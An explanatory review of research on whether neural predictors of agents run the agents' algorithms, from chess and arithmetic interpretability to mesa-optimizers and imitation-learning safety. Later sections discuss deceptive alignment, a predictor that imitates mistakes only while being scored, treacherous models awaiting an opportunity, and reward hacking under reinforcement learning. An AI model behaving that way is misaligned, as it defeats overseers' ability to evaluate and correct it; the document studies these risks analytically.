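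In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two different first moves a probability of about a half each. Disturbing the square where one line's later move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as would happen if it weighed the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though they were faint by then.

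But the parts of the network that mattered varied with the position. One attention head mattered most when checkmate was near, another mattered more when it was not, and the effects depended on which of the moves landed on the same square. A textbook search, by contrast, takes the same steps in every position. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and the results fit a mixture better than a copy of the search. In that mixture, the network follows and weighs a few lines, using parts that specialise in certain kinds of position.

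### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network by finding the move it would have chosen had it stopped after each layer. Play improves with depth, and the last three layers alone raise the network's rating from 1117 to 2268. But in many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer and no longer did by the final one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these, which they called *forgotten puzzles*.

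They repeated the earlier tests on this set and found that the network still looked ahead. It represented the later moves of the winning line, disturbing those representations changed its output, and a probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Most of the solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of them, the network's other output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the network's chosen move.

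Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They found a direction in the network's activity that makes it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activity that way in layer 13. This raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the shift. So a preference for safety probably does override the look-ahead. But with the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the shift must do more than remove an override.

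The researchers then ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the mistakes are the network's own failures of prediction and were not learned from the agent it was trained to predict. They occur in positions that had probably never come up in training. A stone-game predictor would make a similar mistake if it computed that taking three stones wins from a pile of 7, but then rated that move lower because large moves had usually been bad in its training games.

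The result is good evidence for a mixture, because the steering experiment intervened on one component and changed how much influence the other had. It also weakens any inference that a predictor containing part of the agent's algorithm will err where the agent errs, since this network contains part of the search but its errors come from another source.

### Predicting an engine's verdicts without searching

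Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The largest network had 270 million parameters. It plays by estimating the value of each legal move and choosing the best, without explicitly examining later positions.

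| System | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that learned Stockfish's verdicts | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's policy network alone | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network can't be a lookup table, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data. It also can't follow Stockfish's search position by position in a single pass through 16 layers. It approximates Stockfish, with a rating about 400 points lower. A chess master who reviewed its games thought it made occasional tactical mistakes, which presumably come from the network rather than from Stockfish.

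Ruoss and colleagues tested only the surrogate's outputs, so its internal computation is less clear. They also varied the depth of a smaller network with the number of parameters held fixed. It solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They suggest that extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a repeated computation such as a search, but deeper networks could also be better at combining rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues note that the surrogate is similar in design and strength to Leela's network, so it may look ahead too.

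### Skill as an internal setting

Search-based chess engines make few mistakes, so networks trained to predict their moves reveal little about how a network stores errors. Predictors of human players are more useful. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games. The networks were not given the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

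Probes of the trained network could identify the piece on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. They could also tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. The untrained network's score on skill is fairly high because the moves reveal a good deal about it, but the trained network makes the information much easier to read.

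Karvonen then used the skill estimate to control the network's play. He averaged the network's activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then added the difference to the network's activity or subtracted it. The table shows how often the larger network then won against Stockfish at its weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
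|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, so the increases are better evidence than the decreases. The large increase came after random moves, which look like the play of very weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network was probably predicting bad moves because bad moves usually follow bad moves, although it could have predicted better ones.

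This suggests that the network has one shared body of chess ability and an estimate of skill that affects which move it outputs, rather than a separate procedure for each kind of player. The capped expert in the stone game has the same layout, with a cut-off in place of the skill estimate. If this reading is right, the network is a surrogate, because a weak player has no stronger ability to hold back.

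The evidence for the layout is decent, but it doesn't cover mistakes. Karvonen measured how often the weakened network won, but not whether it blunders where weak people do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that weakened engines lose more games without becoming much better at predicting weak players' moves, and the same could be true of a network whose skill has been reduced.

### Stronger play from weak games

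A predictor's *temperature* controls how it chooses moves from its predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves at the rates it predicts. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero it always makes the most likely one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

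Suppose a hundred people face a pile of 9 in the stone game, and 40 take one stone, which wins, while 30 take two and 30 take three. A perfect predictor of this group plays the winning move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near zero. The low temperature selects the group's most common move, which removes mistakes when people make different ones but not when the most common move is itself a mistake. If 40 people took two stones and only 30 took one, a perfect predictor at low temperature would lose every time. For the three-move agent, whose choices at 9 are exactly tied, lowering the temperature changes nothing.

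Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 can never outperform the best player in its data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. A lower temperature helps only if the most popular moves are better than the best player's. In their explanation, the third network failed because players rated below 1500 vary less in common positions than weaker groups do, so there is less noise to remove. Most of the gain came from a few positions. The average chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions.

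The experiment provides little evidence about the algorithm, because the proof uses only output probabilities. A lookup table of how often people made each move would improve in the same way. The experiment does show that much of the random part of people's errors is in the spread of the predicted probabilities, where anyone can remove it by lowering the temperature, without looking inside the network. Shared, systematic errors remain at low temperature, and changing those would take something like Karvonen's edit, which can change which move is most likely.

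### Two ways to add on a clock face

These studies look for parts of a known procedure. A more basic question is whether inspection can identify a network's procedure at all, and the standard test case is small networks that do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues analysed one that adds numbers and finds the remainder after division by a fixed number. It does this by adding angles, like turns of a clock hand. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock.

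In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that slightly different networks use another method. A "pizza" network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 and 3, that point lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30° again. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

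The outputs were part of the evidence that distinguished the two methods. A pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while a clock network's mostly does not. In a pizza network cut down to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. The networks gave the same answers but with different probabilities, so a fine enough comparison of behaviour would have distinguished them without looking inside. Neither network adds the two numbers and then divides, so both are surrogates for the rule that generated their training data.

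McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone find 10 + 9 on a clock from the remainders the sum leaves when divided by 3 and by 4. The first remainder is 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The second is 3, so the answer must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 fits both.

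Each unit in the networks responds to a group of numbers that lie close together once the circle has been reordered, and several of these loose groups together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks with up to four layers. Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is, as with the stone-game searches. In the less detailed description they are the same algorithm, which still differs from the adding and dividing that produced the data.

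### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that give the right answers on their own, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one as a chain of logical steps.

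Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed the intervention test perfectly, with 159 perfect ways of matching them to parts of the network. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

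This is a more serious problem than the one Sutter and colleagues raised, because the translations here are simple. But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a false match can't be tested on new ones, which is how Sutter and colleagues' experiments exposed the arbitrary translations. The Leela studies are better protected because they use thousands of puzzles, an untrained network for comparison, and several kinds of test that support the same conclusion. They still show only that a look-ahead account fits the interventions, and a rival account could fit them too.

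Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem of having many valid circuits isn't confined to toy inputs. A positive test for the agent's algorithm in a predictor is therefore weak evidence that the predictor runs it until the same test has rejected plausible alternatives in the same network.

### Tracking what the agent might be doing

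Another line of research starts from the theory of causal states and looks inside networks for the minimum information a good predictor must track. For a process with hidden states, that minimum is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

For the two-mood stone-game agent, the belief after one correct move is 0.7 for careful and 0.3 for careless, so the chance of another correct move is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the general form. The probability of a continuation w after a history h is

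η(h) T(w) **1**,

where η(h) is a row of numbers that summarises the history, T(w) is a matrix that depends only on the continuation, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the result. Here η(h) is the belief, (0.7, 0.3). Because every prediction is a linear function of η(h), it is plausible that a network would store it in a form that a linear probe can read.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested this on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. They trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. A linear projection of its final activity reproduced the fractal, and the match was closer when the log loss was lower. Studies in 2025 by Piotrowski and colleagues and by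 Riechers and colleagues also found belief geometry in networks that had learned to predict, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) has since used Mess3 to study how the representation changes with scale.

If p is the probability that the two-mood agent is careless, the chance of a correct next move is 1 − 2p/3. A probe that recovers p might therefore have found only the network's next prediction, which any accurate predictor has to contain. The mood can be distinguished from the next prediction if an agent plays the same way in two moods that tend to change at different rates, because the next prediction is then the same for both moods but later predictions differ.

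*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, only sequences from several hidden-state processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs far better than they did in controls with random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the beliefs could also be recovered more accurately from the model's activity than from the exact next-symbol probabilities. This study is better evidence for belief tracking than the original experiment, whose process can't separate beliefs from next-symbol probabilities.

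The two-mood agent never computes the probability that it is careless, so a predictor that tracks this probability is not running the agent's algorithm. To compute it, though, the predictor needs the agent's error rates and its rate of changing mood. The geometry therefore favours a surrogate that uses some of the agent's rules. But the evidence comes mostly from probes, and it can't show how the network updates its beliefs.

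*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also notes that the theory describes an ideal learner's states for the sequences in the data, but does not predict how a network will treat sequences it has not seen. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the approach to interacting agents, mentions a 2024 warning that a model can pass the standard tests for tracking the state of its world and still track it incoherently.

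### Whether a student inherits its teacher's workings

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If students regularly ended up using their teachers' algorithms, that would support the argument that predicting an agent requires running its algorithm. Both chess networks that learned from engines are students, and the look-ahead in Leela's network is the best candidate for an algorithm inherited from a teacher.

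Leela's network is a partial case of a predictor running the algorithm it predicts. Its teacher is a search that counts visits and averages results over many branches. Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann and their colleagues looked for future moves in the student network, not for visit counts or averages, so they found features that any look-ahead procedure would share. The teacher also contained a neural network. The student may have learned to look ahead because doing so helps predict the teacher's choices, whatever the teacher's method.

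Two students trained on the same teacher can also differ internally, as in the small networks of He and colleagues and the clock and pizza networks.

A student network's performance seems to depend on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network on Stockfish's value for every legal move and another only on its best move. The first solved 83.3% of the test puzzles and the second 65.7%. They attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 move values but only one best move. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported this.

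Even the move values are results of Stockfish's search rather than steps in it. A student trained to predict the three-move agent's score for each move would need to represent those scores, because its loss would depend on them.

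## What each answer means for goal-directed optimizers inside a predictor

A network that has to predict an agent's score for every move will carry something like the agent's preferences inside it. The concept of a *mesa-optimizer* helps address whether that gives the network a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through parameter settings for ones that score well on a *base objective*, which for a predictor is low log loss. Mesa-optimization occurs when this search finds a model that is itself an optimizer, whose objective is called the *mesa-objective*. Training adjusts the model only according to its outputs, so two models with the same outputs and different mesa-objectives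 score equally well.

The definition depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not on the behaviour itself. Up to a pile of 7, the remainder rule plays the stone game as a player trying to win would, but it is not an optimizer because it never compares moves. The three-move search does compare moves, so it is an optimizer.

A system can also contain an optimizer without being one. In an early discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, a reader pointed out that a model might use planning machinery to predict other agents but choose its own outputs in some other way. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model could reuse that machinery to choose its own outputs, but having the machinery doesn't show that it does.

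The possible answers to whether a predictor of mistakes runs the agent's algorithm have different consequences for this worry:

| What the predictor contains | What optimizes when it runs | For what goal | In new situations | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's algorithm | a copy of the agent's planning | the agent's, as far as training recovered it | errs where the agent would, if the copy has the right limits | overwriting the agent's intermediate quantities changes the output as the algorithm requires |
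| A surrogate that does not optimize | nothing | none | keeps applying its rules, whether or not they still fit | no scores or plans to overwrite, and failure when the rules of the task change |
| A surrogate that optimizes | a planner, perhaps abler than the agent | accurate prediction, or something else | depends on the goal, and the mistakes may disappear | a readable best move in positions where the predictor expects a mistake |

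### When the predictor contains the agent's algorithm

If the agent plans, a predictor that runs the agent's algorithm plans too. It therefore still predicts the agent correctly in the stone game when the rules change to allow four stones per turn.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. This is plainly true of a predictor that runs a copy of the person's algorithm. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the inference that such a system is dangerous. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. The plan affects the world only if something carries it out, and an imitator uses it only to work out what the person would do next.

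This is a good reply to the idea that the routine would pursue its goals on its own. It is less reassuring when developers sample a predictor's outputs and act on them, as they do when they let a language model run commands on a computer. The simulated planner's plan then takes effect. If the copy is accurate, the result is another planner with human goals and limits.

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) is about slightly inaccurate copies. A flexible model that prefers simple solutions and learns to imitate human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. But it probably won't learn that process exactly, so it may plan in ways nobody intended. Krueger's example is an imitator that learns to plan from a person who plans over a limited period, or who wants only a limited amount of something, but doesn't learn the limit.

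The stone game can reproduce this exactly. Suppose the training games never have a pile larger than 8. At those piles, the agent's search gives the same probabilities as a search with no depth limit. The unlimited search is a slightly shorter program because it has no limit to specify, so a learner that is biased toward short programs would choose it. At a pile of 9, the agent errs two times in three, but the predictor would predict perfect play.

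Cohen and Hutter answer that records of human behaviour contain many situations like the pile of 9. An unlimited planner would typically try to gain control over anything that might interfere with its goal. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so the hypothesis that people are unlimited planners fits the data badly. A good imitator of people would therefore do only things that people do. Cohen and Hutter also consider a predictor that models people as human-like in most contexts and as perfect planners in a few special ones. They argue that this is a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset, which a learner that favours simplicity should avoid.

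On this account, people's mistakes are a safeguard, because one losing move at a pile of 9 rules out the unlimited search. A dataset without the mistakes would not rule it out. Cohen and Hutter think nobody could build such a dataset, since people can't generally tell which actions are optimal. That is true in general, but a chess engine could quickly remove the blunders from a million games.

In a later discussion, Krueger called a version of this reply "a very good argument" but was thinking of a different kind of learner. Neural networks often seem to learn a general idea first and its exceptions later. So a network might learn to plan before it learned how limited human planning is, and be dangerous in the meantime. Log loss would correct this quickly where human mistakes are common and slowly where they are rare. In the original post, Krueger also listed reasons not to worry, including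 that errors of imitation may be harmless, and expressed a lot of uncertainty about the issue.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the predictor's insides

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) noted that most work on mesa-optimizers had been informal or semi-formal. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is an exception. It describes an imitator that acts in place of a demonstrator, such as a person, and can ask the demonstrator to choose instead. The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and raises or lowers each model's weight according to how well it predicts the demonstrator's choices. It uses a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all higher-weighted ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it uses gives that action.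 These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models of the stone-game agent remain, the three-move search and the unlimited search. At a pile of 6, both give taking two a probability of 1, so the imitator takes two. At a pile of 9, the three-move search gives each move a probability of 1/3, while the unlimited search gives taking one a probability of 1. The lower probability is 1/3 for taking one and 0 for each of the other moves, so the imitator takes one stone a third of the time and otherwise asks the agent. When asked, the agent makes a losing move two times in three, so each visit to a pile of 9 has a 4/9 chance of eliminating the unlimited search.

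The rule works regardless of how the candidate models work internally. A model might predict the demonstrator faithfully until it finds an opportunity worth exploiting, then recommend something disastrous. The imitator does not follow that recommendation unless every other serious model also gives it some probability. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which announced the result, presents it as a bound on how much a mesa-optimizer could accomplish.

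If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays among the serious models for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. The imitator also asks less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

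|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Cohen and colleagues further prove that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator does.

The bounds are very loose, however. With three actions, w = 1/100 and α = 1/10,000, the true model stays on the list with probability at least 99%. But over 1,000 steps, the bound on a bad event falls below 1% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is about 10^(−39,000,000) or less. So the theorem protects against things the demonstrator would never do, but gives almost no protection against things the demonstrator would do very rarely.

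The method did much better than the formula guarantees when Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients. The simulation used about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula would allow a sum of about 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, and no client left.

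The guarantee also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and they can offer no general advice on how to make one. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

Commenters on the announcement raised other problems. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely models and each of the 999 false ones goes wrong at a different step. At each of those steps one model disagrees with the rest, so the imitator has to ask a question, and the answer eliminates only that model. The imitator ends up asking about a thousand questions. In a realistic set of models of a person, the true one might also start with an astronomically small weight. The reply was that most false models make mistakes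 early and often, so the first observations eliminate them in large batches. After that, the number of questions depends on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one.

One commenter sketched an algorithm for demonstrators who never choose at random. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total weight of the treacherous models and δ is a lower bound on the weight of the true one. This would be feasible if ε/δ were a thousand, but another commenter thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the approach useless.

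Training a neural network is also more like finding a single likely model than keeping a weighted list of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover the predictors that developers actually train.

### When the surrogate does not optimize

A predictor that uses a lookup table or the remainder rule has no inner goal, because nothing in it compares actions. A system can therefore predict a planner without planning itself.

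The predictor's behaviour is harder to foresee in one respect because it has no goal. Anyone who knows an optimizer's goal and abilities can often work out what it will do in a new situation, because it will look for whatever serves the goal. That method does not work for a set of rules that happened to fit the training data. For example, once players may take four stones, the "leave 4" rule blunders at a pile of 6, making a move that the agent would not make and that serves nobody's goal.

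Cohen and Hutter's main argument is weaker for a surrogate than for an accurate copy. An imitator does only what people do as long as it imitates well, but a surrogate's accuracy in training is little evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Its likely failures are incompetent ones, like those of the transformers that stopped reporting odd and even correctly when the share of ones changed. Such failures can still do damage if the system controls something important. But a predictor that fails this way will not work around the people who try to correct it, which is the behaviour that makes mesa-optimizers a special concern.

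It is also hard to show that a predictor belongs to this group. Failure under changed rules is good evidence against a general planner, but the capped expert also errs under the new rules even though it plans well. Researchers may fail to find plans inside a network only because they looked for the wrong kind of representation. Real networks may also be mixtures, as Leela's policy network seems to be.

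### When the surrogate optimizes and errs on purpose

A predictor can contain an agent without containing a copy of the one it predicts. The capped expert, which can play perfectly and errs only to match the predicted agent, is an example. Yudkowsky's actress is more agent-like, since she has her own reasons for making her character's errors.

In a 2022 online discussion, one AI safety researcher distinguished optimizers that are *downstream* of imitation from those that are *upstream* of it. A downstream optimizer optimizes because the system is imitating something that optimizes, such as a human planner. An upstream optimizer produces the imitation through its optimization, as when a planner works out which words a person would write next. A downstream optimizer has the goals of whoever the system is imitating, while an upstream optimizer keeps the same goal no matter whom it is predicting.

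The capped expert's planning helps produce the imitation, but its objective is to win the stone game, and a fixed rule determines when its result is ignored. It therefore doesn't fit either description neatly. A predictor could contain a lot of this kind of planning, as a tool, without having an overall goal.

The researcher thought the language models of the time had downstream optimization, because it was easier to get useful optimization from them by having them imitate a person solving a problem than by arranging a text whose next word they could predict only by solving it. For example, a model might continue a mathematician's step-by-step working quite well but do badly if the text gave the answer first. The researcher added that systems presumably do both kinds of optimization to some degree, and that only experiments could settle the balance. Another participant found the distinction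 unnecessary, because a system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. That is right by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but the two kinds of optimizer have different goals, and the goal is what matters for safety.

We cannot use the agent's error distribution to tell an upstream optimizer from a copy of the agent. Suppose one predictor of the stone-game agent runs the agent's three-move search, and another plans perfectly and aims for low log loss. At a pile of 9, both give each move a probability of 1/3, so we could not tell them apart with any number of observations. A third predictor might aim to win and match the agent's mistakes only while someone is scoring its predictions, and it would have the same record as the other two.

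Even a perfect match between a predictor's errors and a human's doesn't show that the predictor thinks like a human. The match rules out many processes, but it can never rule out a capable planner with an accurate model of human error.

Looking inside the predictor is more promising. At a pile of 9, nothing in the three-move search marks taking one stone as better than taking two, whereas a planner that errs on purpose does mark it as better. A researcher could therefore check whether the predictor internally represents the best move in positions where it expects the agent to miss that move, much as probes found the winning line in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

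But this test detects ability, not a goal. A network trained on games by players of every strength needs the strong players' skill in order to predict their moves, so it will nearly always be more skilled than the weak players it also predicts. That alone is no reason to suspect that it is pursuing a goal.

One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that training would produce an upstream optimizer. An accurate description of a human brain is very long. A system that worked out many of the brain's features, instead of storing them, by reasoning about how evolution and the rest of the world shaped brains would be a shorter program. The participant expected such a system to be an agent, because reasoning this well requires choosing what to think about.

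Another participant replied that clever inference methods are often short to write but slow to run, so the outcome depends on whether training favours short programs or fast ones. A third participant thought that, in practice, training penalizes complexity much more than slowness. The argument is speculative, and even its proponent thought the language models of 2022 were not at that stage.

The most worrying version is what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model has a goal other than the one it is being trained for, understands the training process, and performs well so that training won't change its goal before it can act on it. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, and give two reasons to doubt that imitators would become deceptively aligned.

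One argument is that a planner inside a predictor doesn't need to model its choices as affecting the outside world. Those choices have only ever affected a computation that ends with a prediction, so the simplest model of their effects stops there. The other argument is that if another part of the network already works out what a person would do, the planner's only job during training is to approve that part's output every time, which requires no planning. Training would then gradually repurpose the planner's parameters. They concede that this depends on the network's architecture.

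The second reason assumes that the planner and the part that predicts people are separate. If the planner's search makes the predictions accurate, for example by choosing which lines of thought to follow when predicting someone who has spent two weeks on a problem, training has no idle part to remove. The first reason still applies. It is plausible for a predictor that learns only from fixed records, but not once the predictor's outputs start to affect what it sees next.

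### Prompting a predictor with examples of bad play

AI safety researchers have proposed a rough behavioural test for telling predictors from agents. The researcher gives a model a prompt full of examples in which it has acted badly, and observes what it does next. An agent with a goal should act well regardless of its past record, while a predictor should keep acting badly, because the examples are evidence that it is predicting someone who acts badly.

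Suppose a stone-game predictor has learned from an equal mix of three-move agents and perfect players, and has to predict a move at a pile of 9. With no other information, the chance of the winning move is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. If the player has just made a losing move at a pile of 10, it must be a three-move agent, and the chance falls to 1/3. If it made the winning move at 10, the odds that it is a perfect player rise to 3 to 1, and the chance rises to 5/6. A system trying to win would take one stone in all three cases.

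Karvonen's experiment came close to this test. The chess network behaved like a predictor, playing far worse after 20 random moves. Harder positions may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because adding a skill vector to the network's activations recovered about half of the loss.

The test applies to any kind of optimization that examples can steer. If a prompt shows small, local edits to a program, a predictor should continue with small, local edits. An agent trained to make programs faster may instead restructure the whole program, because that speeds it up more.

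But the test can't distinguish between the cases in the table, because a copy of the agent, a set of rules and an upstream optimizer that aims at accurate prediction would all continue the bad play. A system that normally follows its users' wishes might too, if it took the examples as a request.

Someone can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it for the actions that a successful player would take. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect predictor can then act badly. In the paper's example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1 for certain, any sequence that starts with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and every other sequence gives nothing. The best strategy is to choose diamonds every time.

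Suppose we train a predictor on players who choose at random, then ask it how winners begin. The probability that a random player starts with a diamond and wins is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability that one starts with a heart and wins is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So two thirds of winners started with a heart, and the simulated agent starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would keep playing diamonds and win every time. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the others. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

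Here other players' mistakes affect the choices of an agent that would not make those mistakes itself. The simulated agent avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, because the players in the predictor's data rarely played that well for long. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help, since the predictor already predicts those players accurately.

A related problem arises when the agents in the data knew something the predictor can't see. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of five switches changed from game to game while the other ten stayed fixed, but the experts always knew all of them. The trained network had to guess those five, yet afterward it still predicted that the lock would open, because in its data the lock always opened once an expert had finished. Douglas and colleagues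 use an existing term, *auto-suggestive delusion*, for this kind of failure, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have.

These results count against inferring a simulated agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer who saw the simulated card player avoid diamonds might wrongly conclude that it misunderstood the game or cared about something other than the payoff.

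### What reinforcement learning changes

So far the predictor has been scored only on matching the agent. But after pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results. This training doesn't favor reproducing the agent's mistakes unless they happen to earn reward.

Douglas and colleagues analysed a simple version of this step. The simulated agent plays many games, and the next round of training uses only the games it won. In the card game, a player who starts with a diamond now always wins, and one who starts with a heart wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The odds go from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1, and reach 256:1 after ten rounds in all. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite task of this kind, provided that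 the original players sometimes tried every action.

The experiments tested only one or two rounds of further training. A network trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, and asked to win, scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it went first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. On the padlock, further training cut the error in the network's predictions of success to about an eighth, but the network opened the lock only slightly more often (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%).

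This kind of training weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument, because the target is no longer to be indistinguishable from people. They accept this themselves, and contrast the small risk they see in imitators with a serious one from capable systems trained to plan over the long term. It also makes the difference between the predictors in the table matter much more. Suppose three predictors match the stone-game agent perfectly at piles 1 to 12, and developers then reward each of them for winning at those piles. The smallest change that earns full reward might be quite different in each:

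| Predictor before reinforcement | A small change that earns full reward | Play at a pile of 13 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three-move search | look five moves ahead | guesses, and errs two times in three |
| Lookup table | rewrite the rows for 9, 10 and 11 | has no row |
| Capped expert | remove the cap | always wins |

After reinforcement, only the capped expert plays perfectly at every pile size, including sizes far larger than any in training. A predictor that errs on purpose could therefore become much more capable with very little further training. Evaluating the pretrained model's behaviour would not reveal this.

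Reinforcement learning can also supply the goal that a predictor lacked. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) reports that models can become misaligned without anyone intending it, just because training gave them opportunities for *reward hacking*, or earning reward in ways the developers did not want. The post also describes a talk from early 2024 in which one researcher judged the chance of a catastrophic problem from scaling up pretraining alone to be 5–10%, and listed the selection of misaligned models by reinforcement learning as a separate concern. On that estimate, optimizers that arise from prediction alone are a real though fairly unlikely danger. Cohen and Hutter think the risk is small but do not rule it out either.
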